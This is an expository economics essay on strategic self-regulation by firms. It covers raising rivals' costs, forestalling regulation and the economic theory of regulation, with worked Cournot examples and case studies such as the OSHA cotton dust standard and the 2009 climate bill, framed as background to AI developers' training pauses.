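# Why Firms Restrain Themselves: Raising Rivals' Costs, Forestalling Regulation, and the Pauses of AI Developers

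## Why a profit-seeking firm might restrain itself

Self-regulation is restraint that a firm or an industry adopts although no law requires it. *Preempting future regulations* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) is mainly about the environment, but its examples also include financial exchanges, the licensing of professionals, safety standards and limits on advertising. Some of these restraints cost very little, but others are expensive, and economists have tried to explain why a profit-seeking firm would pay for them. Two of their explanations are strategic. The restraint may help bring on a rule that costs competitors more than it costs the firm, which is called raising rivals' costs, or it may keep legislators from passing a stricter rule, which is called forestalling. Both explanations are relevant to the training pauses that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026.

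If two factories make the same good at the same cost and one installs a filter that the law does not require, that factory's costs rise. Customers who see no difference between the goods will not pay extra for the cleaner factory's, so its owner earns less on every sale and has less to invest. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, draws the usual conclusion that, where nothing offsets the cost, rivals with lower costs eventually drive the self-regulating firm out of the market. Well before that, its share price may fall and it may struggle to raise new capital.

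The law limits a firm's freedom to forgo profit less than many people suppose. American courts defer to managers who can claim some plausible link to the company's long-run interest. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens* (Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor, 2008) cites a Delaware ruling that protected Occidental Petroleum's 1989 decision to spend $120 million, slightly less than half its yearly net profit, on an art museum bearing its chief executive's name. Competition limits firms more than the law does. Reinhardt and colleagues find six conditions under which a firm can keep up conduct that benefits people other than its customers, and all of them involve government intervention, imperfect competition or both. In the first four, the law binds competitors too, or the conduct costs nothing, saves more than it costs, or brings in revenue. In the other two, the firm goes beyond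 the law to deflect or influence future regulation, or to spur regulation that less adaptable competitors will find harder to meet.

### What counts as self-regulation

The definition leaves out motive. Kitzmueller and Shimshack (2012), in *Economic Perspectives on Corporate Social Responsibility*, also define responsible conduct as observable behavior that goes beyond legal requirements, whatever its motive. Some economists would reserve the label for conduct with a suitable motive, but that would be awkward here because the motive is in dispute.

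Self-regulation differs from a negotiated agreement, in which a firm promises something and the government promises something in return, such as an exemption or a delay in legislating. A firm that regulates itself has no such promise and bears the risk that legislators will act anyway. Self-regulation also differs from lobbying, because a firm can lobby officials without changing its own conduct. One company may do all three at the same time, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which one influenced legislators.

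A firm can restrain itself alone or together with the rest of its industry. Joint restraint has a free-rider problem, because every member benefits from the industry's better reputation whether or not it paid for the improvement. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the shares of other chemical companies also fell. In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a program of environmental and safety codes. Lenox reports from earlier work with Andrew King that dirtier firms tended to join the program, and that members cut their toxic emissions no faster than non-members did. Signing a code is therefore poor evidence of restraint, and an observer has to look for a change in what the firm does.

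### The economic theory of regulation

Both strategic explanations assume that private interests shape public rules and that some firms benefit from those rules. George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* argued that industries usually acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. The article did the most to unsettle the older view that governments regulate to correct market failures for the public's benefit. Stigler accepted that some rules burden an industry, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey, but he thought them exceptional. Later writers use the term "regulatory capture" for regulation that comes to serve an industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

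The argument depends on how much time and money it takes to participate in politics. A voter who loses a few dollars a year to a rule has no reason to spend an evening learning about it, while the companies that gain have a strong incentive to organize, contribute to campaigns and supply expertise. Stigler's leading case is the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. By his figures, the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that it preferred the quota because existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer.

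His study of trucking is closer to the present subject. Trucks began to take short-haul freight from the railroads in the 1920s, and by the early 1930s every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served a single railroad station but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more, and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found higher weight limits for four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances (and so faced less competition from trucks), and where the roads were better. Together these variables account for about half of the variation between states. The finding on roads fits a public-interest account equally well, since heavy trucks ruin poor roads, but the finding on rail distances is much harder to explain that way.

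Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the argument into mathematical form and in doing so qualified it. Let N be the number of voters and n the number who gain from a rule. Let f be the net probability that a gainer supports the regulator and h the net probability that a loser opposes. The regulator tries to make the majority M as large as possible:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

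As the winners gain more and the losers pay more, each further dollar transferred adds less support and provokes more opposition. The regulator therefore stops when the added support equals the added opposition, before the winners have received all they could extract. Even an industry that wins outright gets less from a regulator than it would from a well-run private cartel. Peltzman also shows that a regulator can gain by treating members of the same group differently, so some producers may lose from a rule that benefits most of them.

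Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, moved further from the idea that a single group wins. In his model, groups compete by exerting pressure, and the outcome depends partly on deadweight cost, the part of one side's loss that nobody else gains. When a policy wastes more, the groups it subsidizes press less hard for it and taxpayers press harder against it. This competition can thus produce both rules that correct market failures and rules that favor the powerful.

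The most important point for self-regulation is that a rule costs some firms in an industry more than others. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, recounts how Peltzman made this point again in later work. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to close or sell. Regulation does not always favor large firms, however. Under the oil quota, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, which Stigler attributed to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

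Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, combined this theory with the study of raising rivals' costs. In their model, a rule's value to each group of firms depends on how much it raises the market price and that group's average cost. This value determines the most the group would pay to obtain or block the rule. They also caution that a rule can raise some producers' profits and still benefit consumers. The fact that a firm would gain from a rule therefore does not prove that the rule is bad.

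### The strategic return

A little bookkeeping makes the two strategic motives comparable. It comes from no published model and only sets out what either motive needs in order to pay. Call the result the strategic return, S:

S = (change in the rule's probability) × (firm's gain or loss if the rule passes) − (cost of the restraint)

Suppose a firm spends $5 million on a restraint that raises the probability of a rule by 0.2, and the rule would be worth $100 million to the firm because it burdens competitors more. The expected gain is $20 million, and subtracting the $5 million gives an S of $15 million. Now suppose the rule would cost the firm $100 million and the same restraint lowers its probability by 0.2. The change in probability and the value of the rule are both negative, so the expected gain is still $20 million and S is still $15 million.

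| Change in probability | Gain or loss from the rule ($ million) | Cost of restraint ($ million) | S ($ million) | Strategic motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +100 | 5 | +15 | Raising rivals' costs |
| −0.2 | −100 | 5 | +15 | Forestalling |
| +0.2 | −100 | 5 | −25 | Neither |
| −0.2 | +100 | 5 | −25 | Neither |

Knowing only that the restraint left the firm $15 million better off would not reveal which strategy it was using, even though a firm wants the rule under one strategy and opposes it under the other. If the restraint pays through its effect on the rule, it would be enough to know either whether it makes the rule more likely or whether the rule would benefit the firm. If the firm is paying to make a harmful rule more likely or a useful one less likely, it must have another reason for the restraint, or its managers have miscalculated. Even when the restraint shifts the probability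 in the firm's favor, the shift must be large enough to cover the cost. With a cost of $5 million and a stake of $100 million, it must exceed five percentage points.

Real cases are more complicated in at least two ways. First, legislators may be considering both a mild rule and a strict one, and a restraint may make the mild one more likely and the strict one less likely. The firm must then calculate a product for each rule, and both motives can be present at once. Second, a firm may be sure that a rule is coming whatever it does, and adopt the standard early because a gradual change is cheaper than a rushed one. The change in probability is then zero and S is negative, but the restraint is still good business.

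### Other reasons for restraint

Several other explanations do not depend on any future rule. Some customers pay more for a product they believe to be safer or cleaner. Some employees prefer to work for a company they regard as responsible, and may accept lower pay to do so. Following a recognized standard can help a firm show in court that it was not negligent. A firm may also restrain itself because activists would otherwise respond with boycotts, protests and lawsuits that would cost it more. Competitors may use a common standard to disguise an agreement to keep prices up by producing less. Owners, managers or staff may also want to prevent harm, even if doing so reduces profit.

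Kitzmueller and Shimshack reviewed the research up to 2012 and found consistent support for the influence of consumers, activists and regulators, but only limited support for explanations based on the labor market or shareholders' preferences. They also quote a 2008 blog post in which Gary Becker doubted that a firm with aims besides profit could thrive against competitors unless its employees and customers shared those aims. Kitzmueller and Shimshack answer that willing shareholders with enough money can sustain such a firm, more easily if it has market power.

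A firm's own statements are also weak evidence of its motives. Reinhardt and colleagues observe that managers may cite social responsibility for a decision they made for profit, or profit for a decision they made on principle. The second kind of misreporting gets less attention, but managers who answer to investors have an obvious reason for it. The two motives can also coexist, since a manager who sincerely acts on principle may know that the restraint also brings a strategic return.

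### Cournot competition

The cost of a restraint and the value of a rule both depend on how competitors respond. Many models of these questions assume Cournot competition, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price is whatever will sell the total. The more the firms produce, the lower the price. In equilibrium, each firm has chosen the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others produce, so none wants to change. The assumption suits industries in which firms commit to a capacity well before they sell.

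If two firms can each make a unit for $10, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they make, then in equilibrium each makes 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $900. If both cut back to 25 units, the price rises to $50 and each earns $1,000, so they have a reason to agree to restrict output. If only one firm cuts back to 25, its competitor earns the most by expanding to 32.5 units. The restrained firm's profit then falls to about $813 and the competitor's rises to about $1,056.

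A firm can gain when only its competitor's costs rise. If the competitor's cost goes from $10 to $25 a unit while the first firm's stays the same, the competitor cuts its output to 20 units, the first firm expands to 35, and the price settles at $45. The first firm now makes a profit of $1,225 and the competitor makes $400.

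## Profiting from a rule that costs competitors more

Most rules that raise competitors' costs also bind the firm that wants them, so it gains only if the harm to its competitors helps it more than the rule costs it. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when that happens in a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals. Each rival is too small to affect the price, so it produces until the next unit would cost more to make than it would sell for. The dominant firm sets the price that earns it the most profit from the customers its rivals don't serve.

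When a rule raises rivals' costs, they supply less at every price and leave more customers to the dominant firm, which can then sell its old output at a higher price. If that price rises by $3 and the rule adds $2 to the firm's average cost, the firm earns an extra $1 a unit without changing its output. It may earn even more by adjusting its output.

How far the price rises depends on how customers and rivals respond to it. Let e be the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, f the percentage by which rivals expand when it does, and s the dominant firm's share of the market. With the dominant firm's output unchanged, Salop and Scheffman's condition implies:

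price rise = (rise in rivals' marginal cost) ÷ (1 + e ÷ [(1 − s) × f])

Suppose the elasticity of demand (e) is 0.5, the elasticity of the rivals' supply (f) is 2, and the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market. Each dollar that a rule adds to the rivals' marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, then raises the price by about 62 cents, so the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than 62 cents to its own average cost. If customers can easily switch to another product and e is 2, the figure falls to about 29 cents. Firms that sell something hard to replace therefore have the most to gain from this strategy.

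One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is Pennington, an antitrust case about coal mining. In Oliver Williamson's interpretation, an industry-wide wage contract raised costs for every producer, but it hurt the small mines most because they relied more on labor than the large, mechanized producers did. A large producer could therefore profit from paying its own miners more.

### Why this differs from predatory pricing

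In predatory pricing, a firm sells below cost until its rivals leave the market, then raises its price to recover its losses. This is risky for a large firm because it sells more than its rivals and so loses money faster, and it cannot be sure of recovering the losses later.

A dominant firm can raise its rivals' costs without starting a price war or holding large reserves. A rival with higher costs cuts its output, so the dominant firm's profit can rise immediately, even if every rival stays in business. Salop and Scheffman point out that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing. Such a standard may also be hard to reverse, which makes the strategy more credible than a temporary price cut.

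*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman 1986, published 1987), a more general treatment, added that a firm can gain without any power over the price. A small producer that can comply cheaply also gains when its competitors' higher costs push up the market price. The paper also found that the price usually rises but can fall, that rivals' profits can rise or fall, and that the economy as a whole can benefit if production moves from a high-cost rival to a more efficient dominant firm.

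### Two firms of similar size

For two firms of similar size, Cournot competition gives an exact condition. Let the price be P = a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output, and let their unit costs be c1 and c2. Firm 1's profit is its margin times its output:

(a − bq1 − bq2 − c1) × q1

This profit is highest where a small change in q1 no longer affects it, which gives a − 2bq1 − bq2 − c1 = 0. Firm 2 has the same equation with the subscripts exchanged. Solving the two together gives:

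q1 = (a − 2c1 + c2) ÷ 3b

P = (a + c1 + c2) ÷ 3

firm 1's profit = (a − 2c1 + c2)² ÷ 9b

Suppose a rule adds t1 to firm 1's unit cost and t2 to firm 2's. The bracket in the profit formula changes by t2 − 2t1, so as long as both firms keep producing, firm 1 gains only if its rival's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. This is because, in the price equation, the price rises by only a third of the combined increase in costs, which more than covers t1 only if t1 + t2 is more than three times t1.

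With P = 100 − Q and unit costs of $40, each firm makes 20 units, sells them at $60 each and earns $400. The table shows the results of four possible rules.

| Added cost per unit, firm 1 and firm 2 ($) | Price ($) | Firm 1's profit ($) | Firm 2's profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60.0 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 and 12 | 65.3 | 455 | 178 |
| 4 and 8 | 64.0 | 400 | 256 |
| 4 and 6 | 63.3 | 374 | 300 |
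| 4 and 4 | 62.7 | 348 | 348 |

Firm 1 loses $26 under the rule that adds $4 to its costs, even though the rule adds $6 to firm 2's. So showing that a rule would burden a firm's competitors more does not show that the firm would profit from it.

Equal burdens hurt both firms here because every unit costs a firm the same to make. Salop and colleagues describe an exception in competitive industries where some output costs more to make than the rest. Suppose old plants barely break even at the market price, and a rule adds $5 a unit to their costs but nothing to the costs of newer plants. If customers still need some of the old plants' output, the price rises by $5, and the owners of newer plants collect the increase on everything those plants produce. Even if every company owned both kinds of plant in the same proportion, all of them could gain, because the rule would reduce the industry's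 output much as a price-fixing agreement would.

### More firms, and firms the rule does not reach

With N firms, a firm profits from the rule only if its rivals' unit costs rise on average by more than N/(N − 1) times as much as its own. The multiple is 2 with two firms, 1.5 with three, 1.25 with five and about 1.1 with ten. It falls because a more competitive industry passes on more of a general cost increase to customers. When costs rise equally for all firms, two firms pass on two-thirds of the increase and ten firms pass on ten-elevenths.

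In an industry with only two firms, both cannot gain from such a rule, because each would need the other's cost to rise by more than twice its own. In a larger industry, several firms can gain together. If a rule adds $4 a unit to the costs of three firms in a five-firm industry and $12 to the costs of the other two, each of the three sees its competitors' costs rise by $8 on average. That is twice its own increase, well above the 1.25 times it needs to gain, so the three share an interest in the rule.

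The condition is much harder to meet when the rule does not bind every competitor. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, studied domestic firms that compete with importers. A bound firm gains only if the average cost increase among the other bound firms is more than N/(M − 1) times its own, where N is the number of firms in the market and M is the number the rule binds. If two of the five firms in a market are foreign and therefore not bound, the multiple rises from 1.25 to 2.5. The foreign firms gain from any such rule because it raises the price but not their costs.

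### Fixed costs and newcomers

Other rules impose a fixed cost, such as a testing laboratory or a license, that is the same however much the firm produces. A $100 compliance bill comes to $5 a unit for a firm that makes 20 units and $20 a unit for a firm that makes five. The burden is heavier for smaller firms, but that does not by itself help the larger firm. The bill leaves the cost of an extra unit unchanged, so the firms already in the market have no reason to produce less, and the price stays the same. The larger firm gains only if a competitor leaves or a newcomer decides not to enter.

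In the earlier example, two firms earn $400 each. Suppose a third firm with the same unit cost could enter by spending $150 on a plant. With three firms in the market, the price would be $55 and each would earn $225, so the newcomer would enter and make $75 after paying for its plant. Now suppose a rule requires every firm to spend $100 on compliance. The newcomer would lose $25, so it stays out. The two established firms also pay the $100, which leaves them with $300 each, compared with $225 without the rule. They gain even though the rule costs them as much as it would cost the newcomer.

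Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that standards burden firms unevenly and can raise the market price by more than they raise costs for the firms that comply most cheaply. Bartel and Thomas (1985; journal version 1987), in *Predation through Regulation*, identified two sources of this unevenness. Some firms, often because they are small, pay more per unit of output to meet the same rule, and inspectors enforce some rules more strictly against certain firms. They cite earlier research showing that small mines closed after the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969. They also note that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held new plants to stricter standards than old ones, which protects companies with existing plants.

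To estimate the effect of regulation on profits, Bartel and Thomas compared American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. They measured regulation by how much each industry spent on pollution control and how much it paid in penalties to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They concluded that large, unionized firms in the North and Midwest were gaining at the expense of small, non-union firms in the South and West.

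Their profit estimates support only part of that conclusion. For an industry with average characteristics, more regulation slightly lowered the return on assets. The estimated effect was positive in the most heavily unionized industries and in those most concentrated in the North and Midwest, but it was not positive at any plant size when the other characteristics were average. The results for wages were stronger, and Bartel and Thomas suggest that workers may have captured most of the gains. They also warn that their measure of profit was poor. They had data on industries, not individual firms, so they could not observe one firm gaining from another's loss.

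### The cotton dust standard

Studies of share prices can look at firms individually. They usually predict a share's return from the movement of the whole market and treat the difference between the actual and predicted returns as the effect of the event being studied. The best-known share-price study of this question concerns cotton dust, which can cause byssinosis, a lung disease, in textile workers. OSHA's limits on the dust took effect in 1980, and the Supreme Court upheld them in June 1981.

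Maloney and McCormick examined the monthly returns of 14 textile firms over twelve months and found that shares of both cotton firms and makers of man-made fibers had done better than predicted. This was evidence that investors expected a costly safety rule to raise the profits of the firms that had to follow it.

Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, disputed it. They used daily returns around 17 events in the rule's development. No single event moved the shares by a statistically significant amount, but together the events suggested that investors expected the rule to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected. Their best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value, and they found no advantage for the larger ones. They also thought it unlikely that prices had risen much, because foreign producers could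 readily supply more. In terms of the models above, the rule left out too many competitors for the regulated firms to profit from it.

The later study deserves more weight because daily returns around specific events isolate the rule's effect better than a year of monthly returns, which also reflect anything else that affected textile companies that year. The 23 percent figure is uncertain, but the later study leaves little support for the claim that cotton firms profited.

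Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, tried to revive a version of that claim with accounting data for 1974 to 1991. They measured how much revenue textile and clothing firms earned from their assets, equity and spending, allowing for rising imports. Surviving firms were more efficient after 1981 than before, and large ones improved more than small ones. Over the whole period, the number of large textile firms in their data fell from 21 to 16 and small ones from 81 to 46. In clothing, however, both groups shrank by nearly half.

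These results fit the idea that the rule drove out weaker competitors, but they also fit other explanations. Feroz and colleagues had no comparison group of unaffected industries. They attribute much of the improvement to the modern machinery that firms installed to meet the standard, and that machinery would have made firms more efficient even if no competitor had suffered.

### Which firms supported a climate bill

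Kennard tested the theory on lobbying in *The Enemy of My Enemy*. In June 2009, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, but it later stalled in the Senate. Kennard estimates in the paper's appendix that at least about 35 percent of the firms that lobbied on the bill supported it. About a third of these supporters were electric utilities, which the bill would have affected directly.

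Two aluminum producers illustrate the argument. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power that covered nearly 70 percent of its smelting, and it was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Its competitor Noranda had a single smelter in Missouri, which bought power from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

To test whether the pattern was general, Kennard started with 8,216 publicly traded American firms. A firm counted as a supporter if it had disclosed lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it. Kennard measured competitors' likely costs by the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity or, in a second test, had coal reserves. Missing data reduced the samples to 531 firms for the first measure and about 2,700 for the second. When the share of competitors in such areas was one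 standard deviation above average, a firm was about 70 percent more likely than the typical firm to lobby for the bill, though from a low base. Whether the firm itself was in a coal area made no significant difference.

Kennard describes these results as purely correlational, and location is only a rough guide to what the bill would have cost a company. Some firms may also have supported the bill because they hoped for free emission permits, which they could use or sell, but the association held up when Kennard allowed for the permits and other benefits the bill offered particular industries. A separate analysis of manufacturers' share prices after the House vote found losses on average but gains for a minority of firms in many industries. This evidence supports a narrower claim than the early cotton study did, which is that climate rules hurt most firms, but some expect to gain on their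 competitors and are more likely to support the rules.

A firm may not know in advance that it will profit from a rule that costs its competitors more. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, opposed the state's renewable energy requirement in 2004. It then found that the requirement was a much heavier burden for its main competitors, which ran older gas plants, and that it was winning their customers. In 2007 Xcel joined the successful campaign for a stricter requirement.

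### When competitors lobby back

Competitors that would lose from a rule can also lobby, and they often have more at stake. Under the rule that adds $4 a unit to firm 1's costs and $12 to firm 2's, firm 1 gains $55 and firm 2 loses $222, so firm 2 could afford to spend four times as much to stop the rule as firm 1 could to pass it. Salop and colleagues state the general objection that a rule passes only if it raises the industry's total profit, provided each side is willing to spend up to its full gain or loss and legislators follow the higher bid.

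In the two-firm example, that condition is very hard to meet. If the rule costs firm 1 $4 a unit, it fails however much it adds to firm 2's costs, because even with firm 2 gone, firm 1 would earn at most $784, less than the $800 the two earn together without the rule. A rule that cost firm 1 nothing could meet the condition, but only if it added more than $24 a unit to firm 2's costs, and $30 would drive firm 2 out of the market.

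Salop and colleagues also explain why the losers may bid less than they stand to lose. When many small firms share a loss, each has a reason to let the others spend, a free-rider problem that a single dominant firm doesn't have. Firms that expect to be outbid may also spend nothing, in which case the winner may need only a credible threat to outspend them.

A firm can also choose a rule that provokes less resistance. Salop and colleagues compare a rule that brings its supporters $100 and costs their rivals $80 with one that brings $90 and costs $50. If rivals will spend up to their expected loss on lobbying and the supporters must outspend them, the second rule leaves the supporters about $40 and the first about $20. A rule can keep the rivals' losses down by burdening only their most expensive output. Rivals earn little on that output, so they lose little when they stop making it, but the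 price still rises.

Potential newcomers are the easiest target because they have not yet built anything and so have less to lose than established firms. Keeping a newcomer out also raises the price as much as driving out an established firm. In the fixed-cost example, the newcomer would give up a profit of $75, while the two established firms would gain $150 between them. The established firms could therefore outspend the newcomer on lobbying even if it spent the full $75. Customers, who would pay $60 instead of $55, would lose more than either side has at stake, but they are the least likely to organize.

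The historical record fits this picture fairly well. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman and Higgins found no convincing evidence that firms had often harmed competition by raising rivals' costs without the government's help. They thought the theory most useful when a company misuses legal or governmental processes to exclude competitors. Even then, they wanted the facts examined closely, a lesson Scheffman had learned as a young economist at the Federal Trade Commission. Staff there suspected the major oil companies of squeezing independent gasoline sellers, and the companies' documents were full of worry about the independents and hints about shutting them out. But sales figures showed that the independents were growing, partly because the majors were selling them more fuel.

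The bidding model also leaves out legislators' own preferences. In Kennard's model, a policymaker weighs campaign contributions against a preferred level of regulation, so a rule that would lose a pure bidding contest can still pass if the policymaker already favors it. When the policymaker sees no value in regulation, the firm that would benefit contributes almost nothing, while the firm that would lose keeps paying to prevent a change of mind. Kennard finds this pattern in the lobbying over the Kyoto climate treaty under President George W. Bush, nearly all of which came from opponents. A firm that stands to gain from a rule may therefore stay silent for years and support it only once legislators become interested.

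## How one firm's restraint can bring on a rule

A firm that would profit from a rule still has to get it passed, and its own restraint helps only if it changes what the regulator decides. Economists have described two ways in which one firm's early action can lead to a stricter rule. The firm may develop a cheaper way to comply, which lowers the rule's cost to society. Or compliance may have been cheap all along, and the regulator learns this from the firm's action. Early action could also make a rule less likely, since a regulator who sees one company clean up its factories might conclude that the problem needs no law.

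In both cases the regulator is trying to do what is best for the public, so the firm has to change either the cost of the rule or what the regulator believes about that cost. Either one produces the change in probability in the strategic return. The firm doesn't have to outspend its competitors, which it would have to do in the bidding model.

### Innovation and the revised standard

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller 2006) models the effect of cheaper compliance as a four-stage game. It begins when the regulator announces a future standard for the whole industry, such as a 10 percent cut in the pollution from each gallon of gasoline. Meeting the standard raises the cost of every unit, and customers do not care whether the product meets it. With existing technology the standard may cost more than it is worth, so the regulator is counting on the firms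 to find a cheaper way to comply.

Each firm then decides how much to spend on research, which in this model only lowers the cost of complying. After seeing the results, the regulator raises or lowers the standard to the level that is now best for society. Finally, the firms compete for customers, and each firm's costs depend on its own research and the revised standard.

The results depend on this revision. Regulators can rarely commit themselves or their successors to a standard, so a firm planning its research has to expect the standard to change in response. Under a fixed standard, a firm would do research only to save itself money, but when the standard can change, a breakthrough may also tighten the rule for the firm and its competitors.

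In equilibrium, each firm innovates up to the point where a little more innovation would bring in exactly as much as it cost:

cost reduction + raising rivals' costs = ratchet effect + spillover + research cost

The cost reduction is the profit a firm gains by meeting the standard more cheaply. The next term is the profit it gains because its success leads the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises its competitors' costs. The ratchet effect is the profit it loses because the tighter standard binds it too. Spillover is the profit it loses when competitors copy its technology and cut their own costs, and the research cost is what it spends on the research.

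In a Cournot duopoly, a firm's gain from raising its rival's costs outweighs the ratchet effect only if the tighter standard raises the rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as the firm's own. The same condition applies to any other rule.

### Why a monopolist does no research

Puller chose figures for demand, pollution and costs and calculated the outcome for one firm and for two identical firms. In the table, the standard is the share of each unit's pollution that firms must eliminate, and innovation is in arbitrary units. The last column compares the improvement over no regulation with the largest improvement possible.

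| Industry and regulator | Standard | Innovation per firm | Share of possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, fixed standard | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopoly, revisable standard | 0.77 | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms, fixed standard | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, revisable standard | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist that expects the regulator to revise the standard does no research, because research would raise its costs. Under Puller's formulas, a monopolist that does no research faces a standard of 0.77 and a unit cost of about 0.168, on a scale where 1 is the highest price any customer would pay. If it innovated by 0.12, as it does when the standard is fixed, the regulator would respond by raising the standard to about 0.88, and the unit cost would rise to about 0.174. The monopolist would also have to pay for the research.

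Two competing firms innovate almost as much as they would under a fixed standard because, Puller explains, neither can hold the standard down alone. If one stops its research, the other can carry on, and the first will face a stricter rule without the technology to meet it cheaply. Neither firm wants a strict standard. Because they are identical, any tightening raises their costs equally and hurts them both. They would be better off if both did less research, but competition prevents it. Puller warns that an industry could avoid this competition by doing all its research through a joint venture, though not if members remain free to do their own research as well.

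The figures for two firms assume that neither can copy the other. When Puller lets part of each firm's technology leak to its rival, innovation falls steadily, from 0.08 with no leakage to 0 when the share leaked reaches 0.8. The standard falls from 0.97 to 0.90. Society still gets roughly 90 percent of the possible gain, but firms no longer have a strategic motive to innovate. A firm can raise its rivals' costs this way only if patents or secrecy keep them from using its method. AI companies that share their safety methods would likewise lose this advantage, since competitors could use those methods to comply with any rule that required them.

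A firm's incentive to innovate also depends on the form of the rule. Puller also considers a tax on each ton of emissions. When pollution becomes cheaper to prevent, the best tax falls, so innovation lowers the tax for both the innovator and its competitors. This reverses both strategic effects. A firm has an extra reason to innovate because its own tax will fall, and a reason to hold back because its rivals' tax will fall too. Tradable pollution permits have the same effect if the regulator auctions them.

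### When one firm is far ahead

The strategy works only if the firms differ, and Puller examined how much they must differ. One parameter in the model determines how much a given standard adds to a firm's unit cost. Puller held it at 0.25 for the stronger firm and raised it from 0.25 to 0.90 for the weaker firm.

When the weaker firm's parameter is only moderately higher, the regulator eases the standard to keep the two firms competing, and the leader has almost no reason to innovate more. When the parameter is between 0.6 and 0.8, the leader does far more research, and the regulator sets a standard so strict that the weaker firm's costs exceed the price the leader would charge as a monopolist. The weaker firm then leaves the market, and the regulator accepts the monopoly because the leader's innovation makes a very clean product affordable. From 0.8 upward, the regulator does best not to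 regulate, so both firms produce at the same low cost, earn large profits and go on polluting.

A leader can therefore fail to get the rule it wants by being either too far ahead or not far enough ahead. Puller cautions that the results are sensitive to the functions and figures chosen, and leaves testing the model against data to later research. The exact ranges are therefore not estimates for any real industry.

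The American refrigerator maker Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient designs and then lobbied for stronger efficiency standards. A vice-president of Maytag, a competitor, complained that Whirlpool believed regulations "can be used to their competitive advantage." Maytag had its own reasons to describe the lobbying that way, but when the Department of Energy set refrigerator standards in 1998, it was also concerned that requiring the more advanced firm's level of efficiency might raise antitrust problems.

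### A signal that compliance is cheap

Puller's model assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. In practice, a regulator often depends on the industry for that figure, and most of the industry has reason to exaggerate it. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) describes a government that does not know whether a clean technology is cheap or expensive, and two firms that do. One of the firms can use the technology at a lower cost than the other.

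Denicolò assumes that the better-placed firm would profit from the rule even if compliance were expensive, because its competitor would suffer more. The firm would therefore tell the government that compliance is cheap whether or not that was true, so the government has no reason to believe the claim. Adopting the technology before the law requires it is more convincing, because early adoption costs the firm money, and more so when the technology is expensive.

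A numerical example that fits these assumptions shows how the signal works. Suppose the price is 120 minus total output, and the old technology costs the firms nothing to run but does $20 of damage for each unit produced. With no rule, each firm earns $1,600, and the industry's net benefit to society (profits plus customers' gains, minus the damage) is $4,800. The clean technology costs the leader either $3 or $15 a unit, and costs the competitor $30 a unit more than the leader. A rule requiring it would raise the net benefit to $5,074 if the leader's cost is $3 but lower it to $4,050 if the cost is $15. The government should therefore pass the rule only if it is at least about 73 percent sure that the cost is low. Suppose it starts out only 30 percent sure.

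| Leader's cost per unit ($) | Profit lost by adopting early ($) | Profit gained under the rule ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 156 | 801 |
| 15 | 700 | 425 |

The leader loses money before the rule and gains after it. If the two periods are equally long and matter equally to the firm, early adoption is profitable only if the technology is cheap. A government that sees the leader adopt early can therefore conclude that the cost is $3, and it passes the rule. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because low-cost and high-cost firms behave differently and so reveal their costs.

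Denicolò finds that a firm will send such a signal only under several conditions. The firm must gain from the rule even though its own costs rise. The government's best decision must depend on the cost of compliance, and the government must expect that cost to be high enough that it would not regulate without new information. The firm must also care enough about its profits after the rule to accept a loss before it. Even an expensive gesture would reveal nothing about compliance costs if the firm would spend the same on it whether compliance was cheap or expensive.

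Early adoption is a less reliable signal of low costs when a firm with high costs can gain more from the rule than it loses by adopting early. If the period under the rule is twice as long as the period before it, the firm with the expensive technology would gain $850 from the rule and lose $700 by adopting early, so it is tempted to imitate a firm with low costs. In the equilibrium Denicolò thinks most reasonable, with these figures, the firm imitates about 16 percent of the time and the government responds to early adoption with a rule about 82 percent of the time. Some of these rules do more harm than good because compliance is in fact expensive. In another equilibrium, the government ignores early adoption and no firm attempts it.

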